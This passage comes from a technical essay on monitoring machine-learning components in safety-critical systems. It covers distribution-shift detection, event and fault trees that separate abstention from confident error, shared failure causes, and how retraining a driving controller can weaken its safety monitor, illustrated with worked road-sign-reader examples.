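| CIFAR-10, newly collected photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% | 91% | 99% |
| Tissue images from another hospital | 89% | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

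The low false alarm rates are partly a result of selection, because Nguyen and colleagues repeated the training until they had ten runs with a rate below 10% and reported only those. An engineer can apply the same filter, because it uses familiar data. But Nguyen and colleagues also chose the settings that gave the highest detection rate on the shifted data, which an engineer cannot do for a shift that hasn't happened yet. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points for heart disease with 50 inputs. Detectron's detection rates on the three shifts were 82%, 83% and 96% with 50 inputs, so D3M's advantage is that it needs less computation, rather than better detection.

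### Does D3M ignore harmless shifts?

Nguyen and colleagues answer the objection about harmless shifts with a theorem and a test on hospital data. They prove that D3M's false alarm rate stays close to the chosen level when a shift is not "deteriorating". They call a shift deteriorating if some other model that does well on the training data disagrees with the component more on the new inputs than on the old ones. But the harmless shift in the objection fits this definition, so the theorem does not cover it.

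The lemma meant to connect this definition with a real rise in errors has a condition that can never hold after a shift. It assumes that the correct labels stay the same and that disagreement between two models rises by at least twice the total variation distance between the old and new inputs. That distance is the largest change in the share of any group of inputs. The inputs on which the two models disagree are one such group, so their share can rise by at most the distance itself, which is half the rise the lemma requires.

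The theorems also describe an ideal version that searches all suitable models, whereas the practical version samples. At a sampling temperature of 1, which Nguyen and colleagues used on all datasets except the tissue images, the probability that a sampled label is "stop" equals the averaged probability that the component gives to "stop". The chance that the label differs from the component's prediction is therefore one minus the component's confidence, and the expected disagreement rate of each alternative is one minus the mean confidence. Taking the largest of 5,000 such rates adds a margin for chance. In that case, D3M is an alarm on confidence scores with a carefully set limit, so errors made with high confidence hardly affect it.

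This also helps explain the hospital result. The researchers trained a model on records from before 2018 to predict which patients would die within 14 days, then monitored it over later half-year periods. Its performance hardly changed, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When they instead trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and mixed in patients over 85, performance fell, and D3M and the other methods detected the drop. Confidence presumably changed with performance in both tests, so neither test includes the difficult cases in which only one of the two changes.

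### Checking after every input

D3M's false alarm rate applies to a single batch. With a rate of 10%, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent batches is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%. A monitor that runs for months needs a limit on false alarms over the whole period.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents such a test for settings where correct labels arrive during operation. It uses a confidence sequence, which is a series of limits that all hold at the same time with a chosen probability. The binomial limit used earlier for selective risk is valid only for one sample size fixed in advance. If an engineer recalculated it after every image and stopped at the first alarming value, chance alone would eventually produce one. A confidence sequence is somewhat wider, but it remains valid when the engineer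 checks it after every image.

Let $\bar R_t$ be the average true error rate over the first $t$ inputs in use. The test computes a lower limit $L_t$ for it, and an upper limit $U$ for the error rate under normal conditions:

$$P(\bar R_t \ge L_t \text{ for all } t) \ge 1 - \alpha_1, \qquad P(R_0 \le U) \ge 1 - \alpha_2.$$

It raises an alarm when $L_t > U + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated increase. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2$, whatever kind of shift occurs.

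The guarantee does not cover how long detection takes. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a related scheme whose expected delay is inversely related to the increase in error, so small degradations take longest to find. The running average adds further delay. Suppose the sign reader's upper limit $U$ is 6.4% and the tolerance is 5 points. If its error rate is 20% from the first day, the average is above 11.4% almost immediately, and the only delay is the time the test's lower limit takes to become tight enough. If the component first works normally on 10,000 images, their low error rate holds the average down, and it passes 11.4% only after about 7,400 more images at the higher error rate. An engineer can restart the average at intervals, but each restart needs its own share of the permitted false alarm probability.

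### The same test without labels

Amoukou and colleagues replace the missing labels with an error estimator, a second model that predicts from the input how large the component's error will be. Its predictions are too inaccurate to work well directly in the labelled test, so the researchers use the estimator only to flag inputs that probably have a high error. They set its threshold on labelled data so that fewer than 20% of the flags are false.

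In use, the share of inputs with a high error is at least

$$P(\text{flagged}) - P(\text{flagged, but error low}).$$

The monitor can count the first term without labels. For the second, it takes the value from the old labelled data and assumes that false flags have not become more common. Suppose it normally flags 5% of images, with false flags making up 1 percentage point of that, and now flags 12%. If the assumption holds, at least 11% of images now have a high error, compared with 4% correctly flagged before. A confidence sequence around these shares turns the comparison into an alarm. But if fog makes the estimator flag signs that are clear and correctly read, false flags might account for 8 of the 12 points, and the alarm would be false.

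The assumption held in only about half of the experiments. In the other half, the share of false flags usually rose by less than one percentage point, so the effect on the false alarm rate was small. The assumption protects only against false alarms. High errors that the estimator does not flag cannot trigger an alarm, so the test misses degradation that the estimator was not trained to recognize.

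The researchers counted a shift as harmful if the same test would have raised an alarm when run on the true errors. The first row covers artificial shifts in four datasets of numerical and categorical records. In the second row, models predicted incomes in one US state and then ran on census data from other states and years.

| Shifts | Harmful shifts detected | False alarms as a share of all alarms |
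|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 83% | 11% |
| Other states and years | 48% | 1.9% |

Feeding the estimator's predictions directly into the labelled test detected 67% of the artificial shifts, with 41% false alarms, and only 1% of the census shifts. The flagging method is clearly better, and it worked even though the estimators explained at most about a quarter of the variation in the errors. In the census test, the shift began at input 3,300 and the alarm came 427 inputs later on average, but more than half of the harmful shifts produced no alarm.

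### What a few labels add

An engineer can distinguish the two snowy towns with a small number of correct labels, but not with any amount of unlabelled data. Suppose the engineer has people check 30 of the sign reader's answers, chosen at random from recent independent images, and raises an alarm if three or more are wrong. Under normal conditions, where the selective risk is 1.62%, the probability of a false alarm is 1.2%. Under the changed conditions, where the selective risk is 16.3%, the probability of detection is 89%. The same change is barely detectable from the abstention rate over 10,000 images.

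The random choice matters because people who checked only the least confident answers would miss the confident errors that make up most of the damage. Smaller degradations also take more labels to detect. Thirty answers are far too few to tell a selective risk of 3% from one of 1.62%.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many guessed ones. A second model, which could be a large general-purpose one, labels the unlabelled inputs. The monitor measures how often the component differs from these guesses, and uses the true labels to correct the result:

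$$\hat R = \underbrace{\eta\, D_{\text{unlabelled}}}_{\text{many inputs}} + \underbrace{E_{\text{labelled}} - \eta\, D_{\text{labelled}}}_{\text{few inputs}}.$$

Here $D$ is the share of inputs on which the component differs from the label guessed by a second model, $E$ is the component's true error rate on the labelled inputs, and $\eta$ sets how much weight the guesses get. Suppose the component differs from the second model on 14% of 2,000 unlabelled images. On 100 labelled images, it is wrong on 20% and differs from the second model on 11%. With $\eta = 1$, the estimated error rate is 14 + 20 − 11 = 23%.

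The estimate is right on average however bad the guesses are, because any bias in them appears in both $D$ terms and cancels. Good guesses reduce the random variation, which tightens the lower limit and makes the alarm sound earlier. Zhang and colleagues use this estimate in the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas and prove that the test keeps the same kind of limit on false alarms, with no assumption about the shift or the second model. The test needs at least one label at every time step. When the loss records only whether a prediction is right or wrong, the component cannot supply the guesses itself, because they would always match its own predictions.

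In some applications, the labels arrive without extra work but late. The hospital in the D3M study knows after 14 days whether each prediction was right. A test that needs labels would therefore lag by two weeks, and a label-free alarm could prompt staff to check a random sample of cases in the meantime. Labels for road signs don't arrive on their own, so a car manufacturer has to either pay people to label images or compare the readings with a map.

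## How should a reliability model represent abstention and confident error?

A reliability model has to turn the sign reader's error and abstention rates into the probability of a dangerous event. It needs three outcomes for each demand (each time the surrounding system needs an answer): a correct answer, an abstention or a confident error. Zoppi and colleagues sort the outputs of their fail-controlled classifiers in the same way. A model that merges confident errors with correct answers because both have high scores can leave out most of the danger.

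### An event tree with three outcomes

An event tree starts from one event and branches wherever more than one outcome is possible. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path, then adds the results for the paths that end in a hazard. Here, the starting event is one image of a road sign. Suppose that fallback mode fails 1% of the time and that every confident error is hazardous.

| Path | Hazard? | Normal conditions | Changed conditions |
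|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | no | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Confident error | yes | 0.015 | 0.15 |
| Abstention, fallback works | no | 0.07425 | 0.0792 |
| Abstention, fallback fails | yes | 0.075 × 0.01 = 0.00075 | 0.08 × 0.01 = 0.0008 |
| **Total hazard** | | **0.01575** | **0.1508** |

Under normal conditions, confident errors cause 95% of the hazard. A model whose only degraded state is abstention would give a hazard of 0.00075, which is too low by a factor of 21. Under the changed conditions, the real hazard is almost ten times as high as before, but that model's estimate rises only to 0.0008.

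It is pessimistic to assume that every confident error is hazardous. If the component reads a speed limit sign as a yield sign, the car may only slow down unnecessarily. An analyst can add a branch for whether a confident error leads to danger. If one in ten does, the hazard under normal conditions is 0.0015 + 0.00075 = 0.00225, still three times what the abstention-only model gives.

In a fault tree, the hazard is the output of an OR gate whose inputs are a confident error and an AND gate that joins abstention with a failure of the fallback. The component cannot abstain and answer wrongly on the same image, so the analyst should treat abstention and confident error as mutually exclusive states of one component, like a switch that is stuck open or stuck closed.

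### How much fallback is too much?

If $r$ is the residual error rate, $a$ the share of abstentions and $f$ the probability that the fallback fails when the component abstains, the hazard is

$$H = r + a f.$$

Raising the threshold lowers $r$ but increases $a$. In the earlier test results, a threshold of 0.9 leaves 80 confident errors and 2,000 abstentions in 10,000 images. The best threshold depends on $f$:

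| Fallback fails | Never abstain | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.9 | Always use fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of the time | 5.00% | 1.51% | 0.82% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 5.00% | 1.58% | 1.00% | 1% |
| 10% | 5.00% | 2.25% | 2.80% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.00% | 5.25% | 10.80% | 50% |

Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 sends another 1,250 images to the fallback. The component would have been wrong on 70 of them, or 5.6%, so the change lowers the hazard only if the fallback fails less than 5.6% of the time. This is Chow's rule again, with the fallback's failure probability as the penalty for a rejection.

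When the fallback fails 1% of the time, a threshold of 0.9 is no safer than always using the fallback. The sign reader is then worth having only because the fallback has other drawbacks, such as slower driving or requiring the driver's attention. At a threshold of 0.9, the car would use the fallback at one sign in five.

Using the fallback often can also make it less reliable. Suppose the system asks the driver, who responds less carefully as requests become more common. If the driver fails on 1% of 750 requests at a threshold of 0.8 but on more than 3.9% of 2,000 requests at 0.9, the higher threshold is more dangerous.

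Systems that can stop safely have a small $f$. According to Zoppi and colleagues, components in traditional railway systems exchange messages in regular cycles, and the system treats a component as faulty if it sends none for many cycles. Repeated abstentions would therefore probably put the system into a safe state. An aircraft in flight has no such state, so $f$ depends on whether the crew or another instrument can supply the missing information. With a threshold of 0.8, the predictions the component withholds would have been wrong 46.7% of the time, so abstaining is worse than never abstaining if the crew or instrument fails on a larger share of the abstentions.

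### A missing alert from a working system

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) corrects a fault tree for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The paper classes both missing and false alerts as malfunctions, separate from loss of function. An earlier analysis had treated a missing alert as loss of the alert function, but a neural network can overlook a sign, and so produce a wrong output, while every part of the system is running and available.

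The example also shows why the analyst has to define a demand carefully. The target is to miss a sign in fewer than 2 of 10,000 taxi operations, or 0.02%. The component processes 12 successive images and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6. If the network misses 10% of images and the misses are independent, the probability that the component fails to confirm a sign is 0.005%, which meets the target.

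Pai acknowledges that successive images of a sign are not independent. Pai assumes independence only to set the requirements and says that engineers must verify them with realistic image sequences. This verification is essential because a network that misses one sign in ten in all 12 images, and never misses the others, also has a miss rate of 10% per image. It would fail to confirm 10% of signs, 500 times the target. If a car acts once per sign, the event tree should likewise count signs instead of images.

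### Can uncertainty serve as a fault detector?

Aravantinos and Schlicht try to connect uncertainty estimates with classical safety engineering in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* (2020). They compare an uncertainty estimate to the built-in tests that detect hardware faults during operation. An engineer who uses one in this way has to do three things:

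1. **List the faults.** "False negative" is too broad. The list should distinguish a missed pedestrian from a missed bicycle, and an orientation error of 5 degrees from one of 10, because the consequences differ.
2. **Detect them.** A fault is either present or absent, so the continuous uncertainty value matters only through the threshold that turns it into a yes or no.
3. **React to them.** The reaction is a matter for the design of the whole system. Aravantinos and Schlicht stress that engineers cannot make a neural network safe in isolation.

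One objection to the comparison with hardware is that hardware fails randomly, for example through wear, whereas software gives the same output whenever it receives the same input in the same state. Engineers usually fix software errors instead of estimating their rate, and Pai notes that aviation fault trees conventionally omit these errors. Aravantinos and Schlicht reply that a network's output can change when a pedestrian in the image moves slightly, and that nobody can predict when this will happen. Pai adds that wrong answers have a long-run frequency because the inputs do. Both arguments justify including an error probability in the fault tree, but that probability applies only while the mix of inputs stays the same.

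The uncertainty estimate itself is also hard to check. If two classifiers recognize the same pedestrian but state different uncertainties, there is no correct value to compare them against. Running a network again produces the same output, and sampling several networks only shows how those networks vary. An engineer can check calibration over many predictions, but not the uncertainty of a single one. Aravantinos and Schlicht therefore recommend setting aside what the number means and counting how many faults it detects at the chosen threshold, which gives the error detection rate.

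Burton requires a separate detection rate for each class of error and warns that some classes may have no effective run-time check. An overall rate can hide poor detection in one class. Suppose 100 of the sign reader's 500 errors are misread stop signs, and the threshold catches only 20 of them, along with 330 of the other 400 errors. The overall rate is still 70%, and applying it to the misread stop signs would give 30 undetected errors instead of the actual 80.

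### A hidden state and an imperfect alarm

The event tree describes one demand under known conditions. The analyst can add the degraded state as a hidden condition that decides which column of the tree applies. If the sign reader is degraded in 1% of periods, and the changed conditions represent that state, the average hazard is

$$0.99 \times 0.01575 + 0.01 \times 0.1508 = 0.0171.$$

An alarm based on confidence scores is an imperfect test for the hidden state. Suppose it goes off in 80% of degraded periods and in 5% of normal ones. Out of 10,000 periods, 100 are degraded and 9,900 are normal:

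| | Degraded | Normal | Total | Probability of degraded state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 495 | 575 | 13.9% |
| No alarm | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 | 0.21% |

Most alarms are false because normal periods are much more common than degraded ones. An engineer who defines "degraded" as "the alarm is on" would be wrong in six out of seven alarms. The alarm is still informative, because it raises the probability of a degraded state from 1% to 13.9% and the expected hazard per demand to 0.035.

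After an alarm, the probability of a degraded state is 13.9%, which can justify a closer check, such as the earlier one with 30 labelled answers. That check has an 89% probability of finding three or more errors in the degraded state and a 1.2% probability in the normal one. If it finds three or more, the probability of a degraded state rises to about 92%; if it finds fewer, the probability falls to about 2%.

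Waiting for a second alarm may add less information than it seems to. If alarms in successive periods were independent given the component's state, two in a row would raise the probability of degradation to 72%. But dim light that causes one false alarm will probably cause the next one too. Missed degradation can persist in the same way. If results were independent, an alarm with 80% sensitivity would have a 0.8% chance of missing a degraded state three times in a row. If it instead always detects four out of five kinds of degradation and never detects the fifth, the chance of a miss stays at 20% after any number of periods.

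### When the component and its monitor share a cause

Shared causes make it wrong to multiply the failure probabilities of a component and its monitor, just as with the errors of several models. Suppose the sign reader makes a confident error on 1.5% of signs, and a second camera that should catch such errors fails on 10%. The product is 0.15%. Now suppose that it rains at 5% of the signs:

| | Rain | Dry | Average |
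|---|---|---|---|
| Confident error by the sign reader | 20% | 0.53% | 1.5% |
| Failure of the second camera | 60% | 7.4% | 10% |
| Both | 12% | 0.04% | 0.64% |

The second camera fails on 10% of all signs but on 42% of those that the sign reader gets wrong with high confidence. The event tree should therefore use 42%, because the true probability that both fail is more than four times what multiplying their average failure rates would give.

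The condition that makes the component abstain can also make the fallback fail. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a slippery road that impairs a car's steering. The car's fail-safe response is to brake, but the slippery road also prevents it from slowing down quickly enough. Sensors that work on different physical principles can reduce such shared influences but often cannot remove them. In the sign reader's case, fog can make the component abstain and also stop the driver from reading the sign. The engineer therefore has to measure the fallback's 1% failure rate on signs where the component abstained, not on all signs.

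A monitor can also depend on the component it monitors through the information it uses. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) analyses a safety layer that guards a machine-learning function and receives information from other learned functions. It proves that the safety layer's guarantee against failures of the guarded function holds if this information is independent of that function. A monitor that uses only the sign reader's softmax confidence does not meet this condition.

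An analyst can handle known shared causes by calculating separately for each situation, as in the rain example. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, do this for single components, because one overall failure rate can hide, for example, a weakness in heavy rain. Two values each for rain, wind and time of day give eight situations. Their method updates a failure estimate for each situation and weights the estimates by how often the situations occur.

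The method also accounts for how little evidence some situations have. It typically starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so if the sign reader has read eight signs in snow, all correctly, the estimated failure probability is 1/10, not zero. The method assumes that the failure rate is roughly constant within a situation, so it cannot separate out a cause that nobody has listed.

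### Bayesian networks at run time

A Bayesian network can represent a shared cause explicitly. It is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow marks a direct influence. Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its values, given the values of the nodes that directly influence it. In the rain example, arrows lead from "rain" to both the sign reader and the second camera. When a sensor reports rain, the network updates both failure probabilities.

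Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, apply such a network to the object detector of a self-parking car. They start with a fault tree for a collision with a pedestrian and turn each event into a node. They add nodes for conditions such as weather, lighting, road surface and speed. Other nodes represent how completely the training data cover the relevant scenarios and how uncertain the detector is, which they estimate with Monte Carlo dropout. During driving, current measurements set the values of the condition nodes, and the network computes a confidence score. This score can fall when it starts to rain, even if the detector's uncertainty stays the same.

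The quality of this score depends on the probability tables. Experts set most of them at first, and simulations can refine them later. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance ran the network in a simulated car park with changing weather, but they do not report measuring how well the score predicts detection errors. The simulations also produced rules for safe operating limits, and two of the published examples conflict. One excludes speeds above 43.79 km/h, while another allows speeds above 56.64 km/h in the same light and fog if rain stays below a limit.

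*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) describes a second network, in which a monitor decides which state the component is in. The network models a group of vehicles that follow a leader and read speed-limit signs. It has six system states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". The monitor flags images whose pixel values differ too much from the training images of the predicted class. In a case where speed and distance were normal, the flag raised the probability of "critical ML failure" from 4% to 54%.

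Without the monitor, the most likely state after some misread signs was "fully safe", even when the vehicle was exceeding the real limit. The monitor corrects this only for images it flags, so an unflagged misreading still counts as safe if the vehicle obeys the wrong limit. Arshadizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor misses some errors, and it also flagged some correctly read signs. They tested it mainly on misread signs and do not report its sensitivity or false alarm rate. An analyst would need both to calculate how likely a failure is after a flag.

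### How better training can weaken a monitor

A monitor's detection rate can also change when engineers retrain the component it monitors. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists, among the weaknesses of such designs, monitors that go out of date as sensors or the environment change. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022), Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli used simulated city traffic to test whether improving a controller could make its monitor less effective.

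The controller was a neural network that drove the car, and the researchers saved five versions of it at successive stages of training. The safety monitor stayed the same throughout. It tracked obstacles with a laser scanner and software that did not use machine learning, and it triggered emergency braking when the car came too close to an obstacle for its speed.

Each version drove in 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random variations. The researchers let the controller drive without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. They then replayed the same actions, but allowed the monitor to brake during the last two seconds before the crash, to test whether it would have prevented that crash.

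The table compares the second and fifth versions, which were the two best drivers:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Share of crashes prevented by monitor | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
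| Twice of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

The fifth version of the controller drove better by itself at every traffic level, but the car with the monitor crashed more often than before. With twice as many vehicles, the controller alone had 26% fewer crashes, while the car with the monitor had 18% more. An engineer who assumed that the monitor still prevented as many crashes as before would have expected an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre, 39% below the actual rate of 0.174.

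Terrosi and colleagues explain that the controller learned to avoid many of the situations that the monitor could handle, which left a larger share of difficult ones. This is enough to explain why the monitor became less effective, but not why the car became less safe. For that, crashes that the monitor could not prevent must have become more common. Suppose the monitor prevents 90% of "easy" crashes and 20% of "hard" ones:

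| | Easy crashes | Hard crashes | Share prevented | Crashes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 80 | 20 | 76% | 24 |
| Fewer easy crashes only | 38 | 20 | 66% | 20 |
| Fewer easy and more hard crashes | 30 | 28 | 56% | 25 |

The controller's crashes fall from 100 to 58 in both of the last two rows, but the complete car becomes less safe only in the last row.

Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. All versions drove far worse than a real product would. Training did not always have this effect, since the car with the monitor was safer using the fifth version than the first. The researchers give no margins of error, and the 4% increase in crashes in normal traffic could be due to chance. The drop in the monitor's effectiveness is much larger and appears at all four traffic levels.

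The replay also left out crashes that the monitor itself might cause, for example when a car brakes for no reason and another hits it from behind. With the fifth version in normal traffic, the monitor raised a false alarm in about 0.6% of the simulation steps. At ten steps per second, that averages one false alarm every 17 seconds, so a real car with this monitor would often brake needlessly.

For the sign reader, the error detection rate of 70% likewise applies only to one trained version. Suppose that retraining reduces its total error rate from 5% to 3%. If the detection rate stayed at 70%, the residual error rate would fall from 1.5% to 0.9%. But if the remaining errors have higher scores and the threshold catches only 45% of them, the residual error rate rises to 1.65%. This retraining raises the residual error rate whenever the new detection rate is below 50%.

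Engineers therefore have to measure the error detection rate again after each retraining, on labelled images not used for training or for setting the threshold. The precision of this measurement depends on the number of errors in the test, so a component with a lower error rate needs a larger test. At an error rate of 3%, a test with 10,000 independent images produces about 300 errors, enough to measure a detection rate of 45% to within about 6 percentage points.
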